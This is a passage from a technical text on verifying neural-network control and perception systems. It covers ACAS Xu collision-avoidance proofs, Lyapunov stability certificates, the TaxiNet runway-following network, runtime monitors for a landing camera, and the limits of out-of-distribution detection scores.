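Proving the third ACAS Xu property does little to show that a drone will avoid a collision. The property covers two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart, approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by about 20 feet. The property is worth checking because a network that violated it would be defective, but it constrains a single output at a moment when that output hardly matters. Avoiding a collision takes a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the next input.

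Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the sequence. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They worked backwards from every such state, one second at a time, to see whether any encounter that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet could end in a near mid-air collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

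Within a minute, the search found encounters that also ended in near collisions under the original, unrounded networks. In one, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks' advisories turned it back. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle θ jumped from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the networks' input range.

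Bak and Tran then looked for narrower conditions in which they could prove safety. With the drone's speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a near collision, but there was one at 964.1 feet per second. This result comes close to the data sheet that trained networks normally lack, because it gives a limit in physical units and a failure just beyond it. However, the proven range has little practical use for drones, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour. The proof also covers only the networks with rounding added, and it rules out collisions only at the one-second checks.

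Random testing would have struggled to find these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of simulated encounters, each with 1.5 million encounters, the same number as in the earlier evaluation. Each batch contained about 17 near collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same height. When one was climbing or descending towards the other, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches contained none.

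### A quantity that always falls

A balancing controller may run for hours, and following every possible path that far is hopeless. Control engineers have a way round this, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They look for a function V of the system's state x that is zero at the desired resting point, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step than before it. If f(x, u) is the next state when the controller's output is u = π(x), the last condition is

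V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than the resting point.

This condition involves only one step, so a verifier can check it over a range of states, but it has consequences for every later step.

A simple example is a pole on a motorised hinge, leaning x degrees from upright. Without the motor, the lean grows by 20% each step, and the motor can remove at most 1 degree per step. The controller removes the current lean x, or as much of it as the motor allows, a rule that two ReLU units can compute exactly. Let V be the size of the lean. If x is at most 1 degree, the next lean is 0.2x. Above that it is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. So V falls for every lean of less than 5 degrees, and the pole returns to upright. A lean of 6 degrees grows to 6.2, and the pole eventually falls over. This controller's operating domain is the region where V is below 5, a limit set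 by the motor's strength.

The proof needs an extra condition for real systems, because their states have several dimensions. A pendulum's state includes its angle and angular speed, and a verifier typically checks that V decreases at each step from states inside some box of angles and speeds. A fast-moving pendulum might leave the box in a single step, and the check doesn't cover states outside it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, prove that limiting the starting value of V prevents this. The limit is a number c below the smallest value of V in the shell of states just outside the box that one step could reach. If the pendulum starts in the box with V below c, V is lower still after one step. Every state in the shell has a value above c, so the new state must be inside the box. The same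 argument applies to every later step.

V also cannot get stuck at a positive level. If V is continuous, it falls by at least some fixed amount per step while it is between that level and c, so it would drop below the level after finitely many steps. Therefore, if f is right, the controller works from every state where V is below c. This proven region lies inside the region of attraction, which is the full set of starting states that lead to the resting point.

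Ledesma Martin and Pauli use neural networks for both the controller and V. They first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then train V to fall along the resulting paths, and finally train the two together while a search program looks for states where V rises. Some versions of V are positive by design, so for those they only need to prove that V falls. To prove this, they divide the box into cells and use interval bounds and on/off variables, much as in the two-unit example. If every cell passes, they check further rings around the box to enlarge the region. They tested the method on a pendulum and a path-following system.

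The proof excludes a small neighbourhood of the resting point because V falls there by amounts too small to verify numerically. Under some further conditions, the result can still guarantee that the system gets close to the resting point, but not that it converges there.

Tools can now handle this kind of proof in more dimensions. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involved a drone flying in a vertical plane. The drone's state has six numbers: two for position, one for tilt, and three for their rates of change. Each of the 80 queries covered a ring of states between two values of V. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool settled more than nine. A proven region must stop below any value of V at which there is a counterexample.

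The stated range may also be much smaller than the range in which the controller works. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the controller holds an iron ball at a set height, and a solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a three-dimensional range of states. Numerical calculations then indicated that the controller works over a larger region than the proof guarantees. Understating the range limits performance, but it is safer than overstating it, which could include states where the controller fails to hold the ball.

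### When the model is wrong

All of these proofs are about equations that someone has to supply. If the pole's lean actually grows by 30% per step instead of 20%, V falls only when the lean is below 3.3 degrees, not 5. A pole that starts at 4 degrees, inside the certified region, goes to 4.2 and then falls over. The proof contains no error, but it was for a pole with 20% growth.

In the competition's drone problems, the equations of motion are a small neural network trained to approximate the motion of a quadrotor. The verifier proves that the controller stabilises this approximation. Applying the result to a real drone requires showing separately that the approximation is accurate throughout the region. The approximation is also a trained network without a stated operating domain.

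The guarantee also depends on sensor accuracy. The third ACAS Xu property covers intruders that the sensors place within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. If an intruder is straight ahead but a faulty sensor places it 0.1 radians to the left, the property does not cover the input the network receives. Engineers who can show that the sensor error is at most 0.1 radians can allow for it by proving the property over a range 0.1 radians wider on each side. Such a limit is easier to establish for a radar than for a network that detects aircraft in camera images.

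### No formula for a pedestrian

The competition includes proofs about image classifiers with millions of weights, but these cover a very different kind of range, so they don't show that similar proofs for camera-based systems are close. Yujie Yang and colleagues point out in Ladner and colleagues' report that most of the problem sets cover either small disturbances around individual data samples or only part of the range of states. For images, a typical query is whether the label of one photograph stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount.

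A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may stay the same or change by one brightness step in either direction, such a proof covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, which all look the same to a person. But if a pedestrian in the picture takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than one brightness step, and the proof no longer applies. One set of problems does deal with a moving camera, in indoor scenes, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 queries, but it only allows movements of roughly a hundredth of a millimetre.

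Proving results for many individual photographs does not prove anything about a whole domain either. For one network that sorts small pictures into ten categories, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct and stayed correct under changes of up to two brightness steps for 66% of the test images. That 66% is an ordinary test score, which a distribution shift can invalidate. For a new image without a label, a verifier can prove that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct, so the network can still overlook a pedestrian in every one of those 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images.

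Faster verifiers would not solve the problem that nobody can write the specification for pedestrians or runways in pixels. A condition such as "the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" can be used directly in a proof about an ACAS Xu network because distance is one of the network's inputs. "The image contains a pedestrian" describes the street, so using it in a proof would require a condition on pixels that is true for every picture of a pedestrian, at any distance, in any clothing, even partly hidden, and false for every other picture. A formula that did this would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, and there would be no reason to train a network. Using a second trained network as the specification would only move the problem to that network.

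Researchers who want proofs about camera-based systems therefore tend to replace the camera with a model that generates an image from a few physical quantities, such as an aircraft's position and heading. The system again has a short list of inputs with units, and the proof holds for the images the model can generate.

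## A camera that guides an aircraft on the runway

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline while taxiing. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, the network estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline, p, and how many degrees its nose points away from the line, θ. A hand-written controller then converts the two estimates into a steering angle φ, commonly with the rule

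φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

For example, an aircraft 3 metres right of the line and pointing 5 degrees to the right steers about 4.4 degrees to the left.

The methods that worked for ACAS Xu could check this rule if p and θ came from accurate sensors, but TaxiNet estimates both from a camera image. TaxiNet is a useful test case because researchers have documented its failures in detail and have also tried to prove it safe.

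### Shadows, crossings and side stripes

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions in which TaxiNet fails. They ran more than 4,000 half-minute trials in the flight simulator X-Plane, with random daylight hours, weather and starting positions up to 8 metres from the centreline. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It passed 55.2% of trials and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated failed trials using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft always passed, so errors in the estimates had caused the failures.

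TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off where a second runway crossed the first, because the crossing hides the painted lines. At 8 a.m. TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and that cloud makes it much fainter. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon failures at fixed positions largely disappeared.

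An ODD for taxiing might well require daylight and clear weather, and a sunny afternoon meets both conditions. But the ODD probably wouldn't also require the aircraft's shadow to stay out of the camera image.

Retraining on a wider mix of simulated images raised the success rate to 82%. Another version, trained on many extra images of the crossing, reached 86% and left the runway in 0.5% of trials, but it did worse along the rest of the runway than other retrained versions.

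The list of bad conditions also depends on the version of the network. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) calculated the starting positions from which an aircraft guided by TaxiNet would leave the runway. Cloud made little difference on the runway they examined most closely, because their version first averages the image down to a lower resolution, which removes most of the change in colour. From some positions the aircraft was safer at night, because darkness hid a side stripe that the network mistook for the centreline in bright morning light. From other positions darkness hid the centreline, and the aircraft left the runway.

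### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way to state a range of images without writing a formula for a runway. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) They trained a second network to draw the runway from a few numbers, then proved results for every picture it could draw. The method has five steps:

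1. The researchers collected 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway and shrank each to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers.
2. They trained a generator to produce such images, alongside a second network that tried to tell its images from the originals. The generator has four inputs: p, θ and two "latent" numbers for whatever else changes the picture, such as the aircraft's position between two dashes of the centreline. A smaller ReLU network then learned to copy the generator, to suit the verification tools.
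3. They connected the generator's output to the input of the taxiing network. The joined network takes four numbers and returns estimates of p and θ, which determine the steering angle.
4. They divided the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all positions in the cell and all permitted latent values.
5. Using these bounds and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

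The runway extends 10 metres either side of the centreline. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting offset if the heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, every possible path reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

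All of this depends on the generator being able to produce every image the camera will take. Katz and colleagues tested this by calculating, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce. Even in the worst case, the two differed by only a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the generator had been trained on these same images, all from one short stretch, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. A small difference in pixels also does not ensure a small difference in steering, so the taxiing network could respond correctly to a generated image and wrongly to the real image it resembles.

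Katz and colleagues limited the latent numbers to values between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often drew flawed images near the original limits of −1 and 1. That was sensible, but nobody can say what lighting or which part of the runway a value of 0.8 represents. The proof's range for these numbers therefore has no physical meaning, unlike the ranges of distance and speed in the ACAS Xu proofs.

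Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) make the same objection in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* and train a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities. Their generator's typical pixel error was 0.032 on taxiing images kept out of training, compared with 0.041 for the earlier generator of about the same size.

Akinwande and colleagues also studied a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, with 10,000 cells covering distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. An earlier verifier, which used a generator of small grey images, had left 38% of the cells undecided. They settled all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. Most of the failures are due to the brakes and not the camera, because at the model's maximum deceleration of 7.9 metres per second squared, the car cannot stop in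 time from about 32% of the starting states.

However, the grey generator reproduces the average brightness of the road scene but not its structure, so this complete set of answers is about pictures that barely resemble a road. The researchers' own colour generator is more faithful, but it leaves 1,825 cells undecided, nearly all because they have not yet analysed them. They trained this generator on simulated images and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

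### A table of errors in place of the camera

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) removed the images from the calculation. They treated the camera and network as one unreliable instrument and measured how often it gave each wrong reading.

They used 11,108 images from Boeing with known positions. They sorted the aircraft's offset into five classes, from far left to far right, and its heading into left, straight and right, and counted the network's estimates for each true class. For example, among 7,035 images with a straight heading, the network's estimate was straight in 67.5%, left in 30.4% and right in 2.1%.

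These percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. At every step, the model draws an estimated offset and heading from the table, the controller steers straight or turns, and simple rules determine the aircraft's next state. The program PRISM then adds up the probabilities of all paths that take the aircraft more than 8 metres from the centreline, which puts it off the taxiway. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, however large the network is.

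Multiplying the published probabilities by hand shows what the program does. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. It cannot leave the taxiway in fewer than three steps, and one path accounts for nearly all the risk over three:

- A wrong estimate makes the aircraft turn right, with probability 0.266.
- Now right of centre and pointing right, it carries on without correcting, with probability 0.199.
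- Now far right, it again carries on, with probability 0.172, and leaves the taxiway.

The product, which is the risk over three steps, is about 0.9%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the values inside the network for patterns that had accompanied large errors on other images. If an image produces such a pattern, the system discards it and takes another, up to ten times. The guard discarded 18% of the images, and the network was more accurate on the rest. With the new probabilities, the risk falls to about 0.4%.

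As Păsăreanu and colleagues state, the table still assumes that the images are independent draws from a distribution that stays fixed over time. Their confidence intervals account for the limited number of images but rest on the same assumption.

Errors in consecutive pictures are probably not independent, because the pictures share the same light, shadow and paint. The figure of 0.9% comes from multiplying three probabilities, which assumes that the errors are independent. In the extreme case where the cause of the first error always caused the next two, the risk would be close to 27%. The guard has the same weakness, since a second picture of the same shadow will probably produce the same pattern. Katz and colleagues' proof avoids this because it allows for the worst image in the generator's range at every step.

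A single table also averages over conditions that differ greatly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) has separate TaxiNet tables for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and put 44 in a neighbouring class with the wrong heading. It classified 499 dark images correctly and put 621 in the same wrong class. A risk calculated from the pooled images would provide only a marginal guarantee, and would be too low for an aircraft taxiing in the dark.

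Another option is to drop the probabilities and assume only that the errors stay below some limit. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this for a taxiing controller, finding the starting positions from which the aircraft stays safe under the worst errors within the limit. The result still holds when errors repeat, but someone has to justify the limit, and a maximum measured on one set of images may not hold for another.

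### Three kinds of monitor for a landing camera

Since these guarantees depend on the images the camera actually receives, a system needs some way to notice when the images change. This is the job of a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system in use and warns or intervenes when its answers should not be trusted. Dario and colleagues, who tested a runway detector inside and outside its written ODD, sort such monitors into three classes by what they compare:

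- An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the written description. For landing, it checks the aircraft's position and tilt, from sensors other than the camera, against the permitted cone.
- An OOD monitor compares the incoming image with the training images, without using the detector at all.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor compares the detector's internal values or outputs with those it produces when it is right.

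The usual reason for monitoring the ODD in aviation is that operating conditions have to match those represented in the training data (Torens and Gupta, 2025, *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*).

Dario and colleagues built a simple monitor of each kind. Their OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and quantity of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. Their OMS monitor records the values in the detector's last layer for correct detections, draws boxes around groups of them, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the ordinary test images. The first three columns below are percentages of all the images, and the last is calculated from them.

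| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Dario and colleagues point out that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors, and that each catches some that the others miss. But the monitors also reject 41% of the images, and rejecting 41% at random would catch 41% of the errors. Among the images that all three accept, the detector is still wrong on 17.7%, a small improvement on the 20.2% for all images. Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance. The researchers consider the loss of correct answers too high for safety-critical use.

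The ranking changed on deliberately damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, when the detector was wrong on about four images in five, the OOD monitor rejected every image and so missed no errors. The OMS monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. One likely reason is that this OMS monitor checks the values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds no runway. The OOD monitor also rejected far too many images in fog. In the thickest fog, it rejected about 95% of the images, although the detector was still right on most of them.

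### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should be judged by whether it rejects the network's wrong answers and accepts its right ones. Much of the research instead tests whether a monitor can tell familiar data from unfamiliar data.

Part of their argument is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test photographs in stages, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) doesn't specify at which stage the photographs left the training distribution. It is much clearer whether an answer is wrong, at least for images that people can still label.

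They also tested how much a perfect OOD detector would help, using the dataset labels to simulate one that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. Across 54 combinations of data and network, the detector still missed errors on familiar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had no label for, which guarantees a wrong answer, it missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on which test they used. A later study of monitor thresholds, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), uses their definition of a good monitor.

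The following table applies the distinction to a landing camera.

| Case | ODD monitor | OOD monitor | OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD, answer right | Accepts it | May raise a false alarm if the image looks unusual | May raise a false alarm if the internal values look unusual |
| Inside the ODD, answer wrong | Cannot help | Helps if the image is unlike the training images | Helps if the error leaves a trace in the network |
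| Outside the ODD, answer right | Rejects it | Accepts it if the image looks familiar | Accepts it if the internal values look normal |
| Outside the ODD, answer wrong | Catches it | Helps if the image is unlike the training images | Helps if the error leaves a trace in the network |

The ODD entries hold only if the monitor can measure every condition in the description, and Dario and colleagues' monitor could not measure fog. About 77% of their detector's errors on ordinary images fell in the second row, where an ODD monitor is useless. An image there may look entirely normal, in which case only the OMS monitor might catch the error.

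The third row is more contentious. Guérin and colleagues' standard counts rejecting a correct answer against the monitor. But a pilot outside the ODD does not know that the answer is correct, and the developer may have no evidence about how the system performs there. An ODD monitor is useful even when it blocks a correct answer, because it enforces the limits within which someone has argued that the system is safe.

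Guérin and colleagues are right about the standard, but that does not mean OMS monitors are the best design. Judged only by errors caught, the OOD monitor was far better on the noisy runway images. The standard can also be applied only to test images whose correct answers are known, so a monitor's score may not hold under conditions missing from the test. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding unfamiliar images to the test for this reason, but developers can add only the kinds they think of.

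*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check, which would discard a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its output normally depends. This could catch a confident prediction based on the wrong part of the image, but a network can represent the right features and still get the runway's position wrong.

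Even counting the network's errors can be misleading when the aircraft is moving. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the aircraft recovered from some positions where TaxiNet's estimate was badly wrong, but eventually left the runway from others where the error was small. They therefore trained a monitor on images labelled by whether the aircraft would go on to leave the runway. At two airports absent from its training data, the monitor flagged at least 95% of the images that led to failure, but at San Francisco 15% to 18% of its predictions were wrong, nearly all of them false alarms. Slowing the aircraft at each warning reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. The monitor performed poorly on one test runway because the runway's yellow lines disrupted TaxiNet's estimates and were absent from the monitor's training data.

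## Image classifiers shown objects they were never trained on

Researchers usually test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection by training a network to sort photographs into one set of categories, then showing it photographs of other things and checking whether some score separates the two groups. Because the new photographs belong to none of the trained categories (a semantic shift), a detector that accepts one has made a mistake.

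The usual training set is ImageNet-1k, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Smaller experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, including airplanes, cats, dogs and trucks. The unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images come from other datasets. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes five that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet-1k. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other categories in the larger ImageNet collection, many of them close to the training categories. NINCO has 5,879 images that people checked by hand to confirm that they show no object from the training categories. iNaturalist contains images of wild species, Textures contains surface patterns, and OpenImage-O contains a varied mixture. Researchers call unfamiliar images that resemble the training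 categories "near-OOD" and very different ones "far-OOD".

AUROC is the main measure of success. Another measure, FPR95, is closer to what an engineer would see in use. It is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

### Four scores

An image classifier first turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer then combines the features into one number per category, f₁ to f_K, called logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the largest of these probabilities as a baseline score for familiarity:

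S_softmax = max over k of exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c).

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Softmax divides all of the probability between "cat" and "dog", with none left for "neither". Suppose the network separates cats from dogs mainly by detecting triangles, because cats have pointed ears. An ordinary cat produces a cat logit of 4 and a dog logit of 1, so its score, the softmax probability of "cat", is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 0.953. The airplane's wings and tail fin are sharper triangles than a cat's ears and produce logits of 5 and 0. Its score is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993, so the airplane counts as more familiar than the cat.

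Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. An airplane with logits of −2 and −7 would score 0.993 as well, although the evidence for both animals is weak. The energy score keeps that information:

S_energy = T log Σ_c exp(f_c / T),

where T is a constant, often 1. The cat now scores 4.05 and the second airplane −1.99, which is easy to reject. But the first airplane scores 5.01, still above the cat. Energy helps when an unfamiliar object produces weak evidence for every category, and this one produced strong evidence for the wrong category.

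A third score uses the features instead of the logits. Let e(x) be the features of image x, μ_c the average features of the training images in category c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis score is

S_Mahalanobis = − min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest category average, measured in units of the normal variation, so a higher score still means a more familiar image. If one feature usually varies by 2 and another by 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first and 16 in the second.

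The last score, log p(x), needs no classifier. It revives Bishop's 1994 proposal using a large generative model, a network trained to estimate the probability density of whole images.

### An oracle that has seen the unfamiliar images

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an image came from a different distribution. Softmax and energy measure how clearly the network prefers one known category, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are. To test how much this matters, they trained a linear classifier on the features that four networks trained on ImageNet-1k produced for both familiar and unfamiliar images. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector does not see the unfamiliar images in advance.

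Even the oracle confused many images from the harder datasets. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error, meaning that the two groups' features overlap and no detector using them could separate the groups. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, since the oracle was linear and a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one cannot. Apart from this limitation, the oracle had a large advantage over a real detector.

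A smaller experiment shows how the overlap arises. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features did not capture that information.

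Sometimes the features do differ between familiar and unfamiliar objects, but the detector cannot identify which features matter. Li and colleagues analysed features from both kinds of object together, found the directions in which the features varied most, and kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.1 on average.

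Extra features can make unfamiliar images much harder to detect. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features, and unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in a single feature, by five standard deviations. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC above 0.999. Using the squared distance across all 1,000 features adds the random variation of the other 999, which lowers the AUROC to about 0.65.

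However, the best selection of directions depends on which unfamiliar objects appear. For one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet categories outside the 1,000 used for training, made detection of textures and wild species significantly worse. A developer who does not know the unfamiliar objects in advance cannot know which directions to select.

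The softmax score can also be low for familiar images, because many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the 1,000 categories and a good classifier divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues found that the scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures received probabilities as high as those of familiar images. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so about two-thirds of the unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. Lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show that a network trained on handwritten digits also returned very low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing.

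A classifier's highest softmax probability falls when an input is ambiguous between the classes it was trained on, so it could flag a case like the fork in the road that ALVINN's novelty score could not detect. But an airplane may not be ambiguous to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which can then label it as one or the other with high probability.

### House numbers that score as more likely than the training images

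A generative model learns what the training images look like as a whole, but it can still assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with Glow, a network that can calculate the density of an image exactly. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow gave new CIFAR-10 images an average of 3.46 bits per dimension and photographs of house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher density. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) puts the AUROC of such a model, used as a detector on this pair of datasets, below 0.10, which is much worse than guessing.

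A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, and averaging five separately trained models did not help. The reverse error did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers, which gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers. Images of a single flat colour received the highest density of all.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house-number images "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning their pixels have about the same average values but vary less. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. New values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 lie closer to the peak, so their average log density is −1.04, compared with −1.42 for the training values. If this explanation is right, reducing an image's contrast should raise the density the model assigns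 to it, and it did for both datasets. The mathematical version relies on a rough approximation and a restricted form of Glow, but it predicts the direction of the gap whatever the model's weights are.

High density also doesn't mean that an image is likely to be drawn. If 3,072 independent numbers each follow that bell curve, the density is highest where they are all zero, yet almost every random draw lies about 55 units from that point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes rejecting inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. This caught several cases that density alone had missed. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) instead proposes accepting an image only if it has a high density and lies in a region with a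 non-negligible share of the total probability.

Li and colleagues reply that "typical" depends on what one measures. The all-zero point is very unusual in its distance from the centre, but the average of its 3,072 numbers looks normal because that average is close to zero for real draws too.

A model of familiar images supplies only half of the comparison needed to detect unfamiliar ones. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) explains that the best possible test divides the density of an input x under the familiar distribution by its density under the unfamiliar one. Using only the first density amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possibilities.

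In one of Li and colleagues' examples, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct centre, 0, detects the unfamiliar numbers with an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the centre at −10 reaches 0.92, because its centre is so far to the left that larger numbers are rated as less familiar. Improving the model of the familiar data can therefore make the detector worse. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained generative models mostly outperform fully trained ones in practice. Stopping training early is not enough by itself, though, since Nalisnick and colleagues' model assigned higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images of house numbers than to familiar images throughout its training.

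### Why every detector misses something

Whatever score a detector uses, it will raise fewer alarms for some other distributions than for familiar images. Let P be the distribution of familiar images and A the set of images that the detector accepts. For the detector to be usable, A must contain most of what P produces, say 95%. The detector then raises alarms for 5% of images from P, but none for any distribution Q that produces only images in A.

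This is harmless if A contains only images that the network handles correctly. But A has to extend beyond the training images, or the detector would reject every new photograph of a cat. The training images alone do not determine how far A should extend. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a region wide enough for cats also contained most of the dogs.

A detector that reduces each image to a single score can also miss a change in how often particular images appear. Suppose two images have the same score and the training distribution P produces them equally often. A new distribution Q produces the first nine times as often as the second but otherwise matches P. The scores then have the same distribution under P and Q, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2021 proof of this kind by Lily Zhang and colleagues, showing that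 two different new distributions can also have the same distribution of scores, so the detector cannot tell them apart.

The right response to an unfamiliar image depends on the type of shift. A noisy image may need cleaning, while a new kind of object may require retraining. Jaziri and colleagues found that common detectors trained on CIFAR-10 separated familiar from unfamiliar images well but were much worse at identifying the kind of unfamiliar image. Their own method, DISC, does distinguish the kinds, using several measurements recorded as a generative model removes noise from the image. DISC still has to accept some set of images, so the first proof applies to it too.

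The proof does not establish how often a troublesome Q will occur. A detector could work very well where unfamiliar objects always look nothing like familiar ones. To guarantee that it will, someone has to state which new distributions are possible.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), worked out what such a statement must contain. They consider a collection of situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. The learning algorithm sees only familiar examples. Detection is learnable if, in every situation, the same algorithm approaches the lowest error its type of detector could achieve there as the number of examples grows. It must do so at a rate that holds for the whole collection.

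If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial type of detector. The reason is overlap. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. A fixed detector has error

(1 − α) × (error on familiar inputs) + α × (error on unfamiliar inputs),

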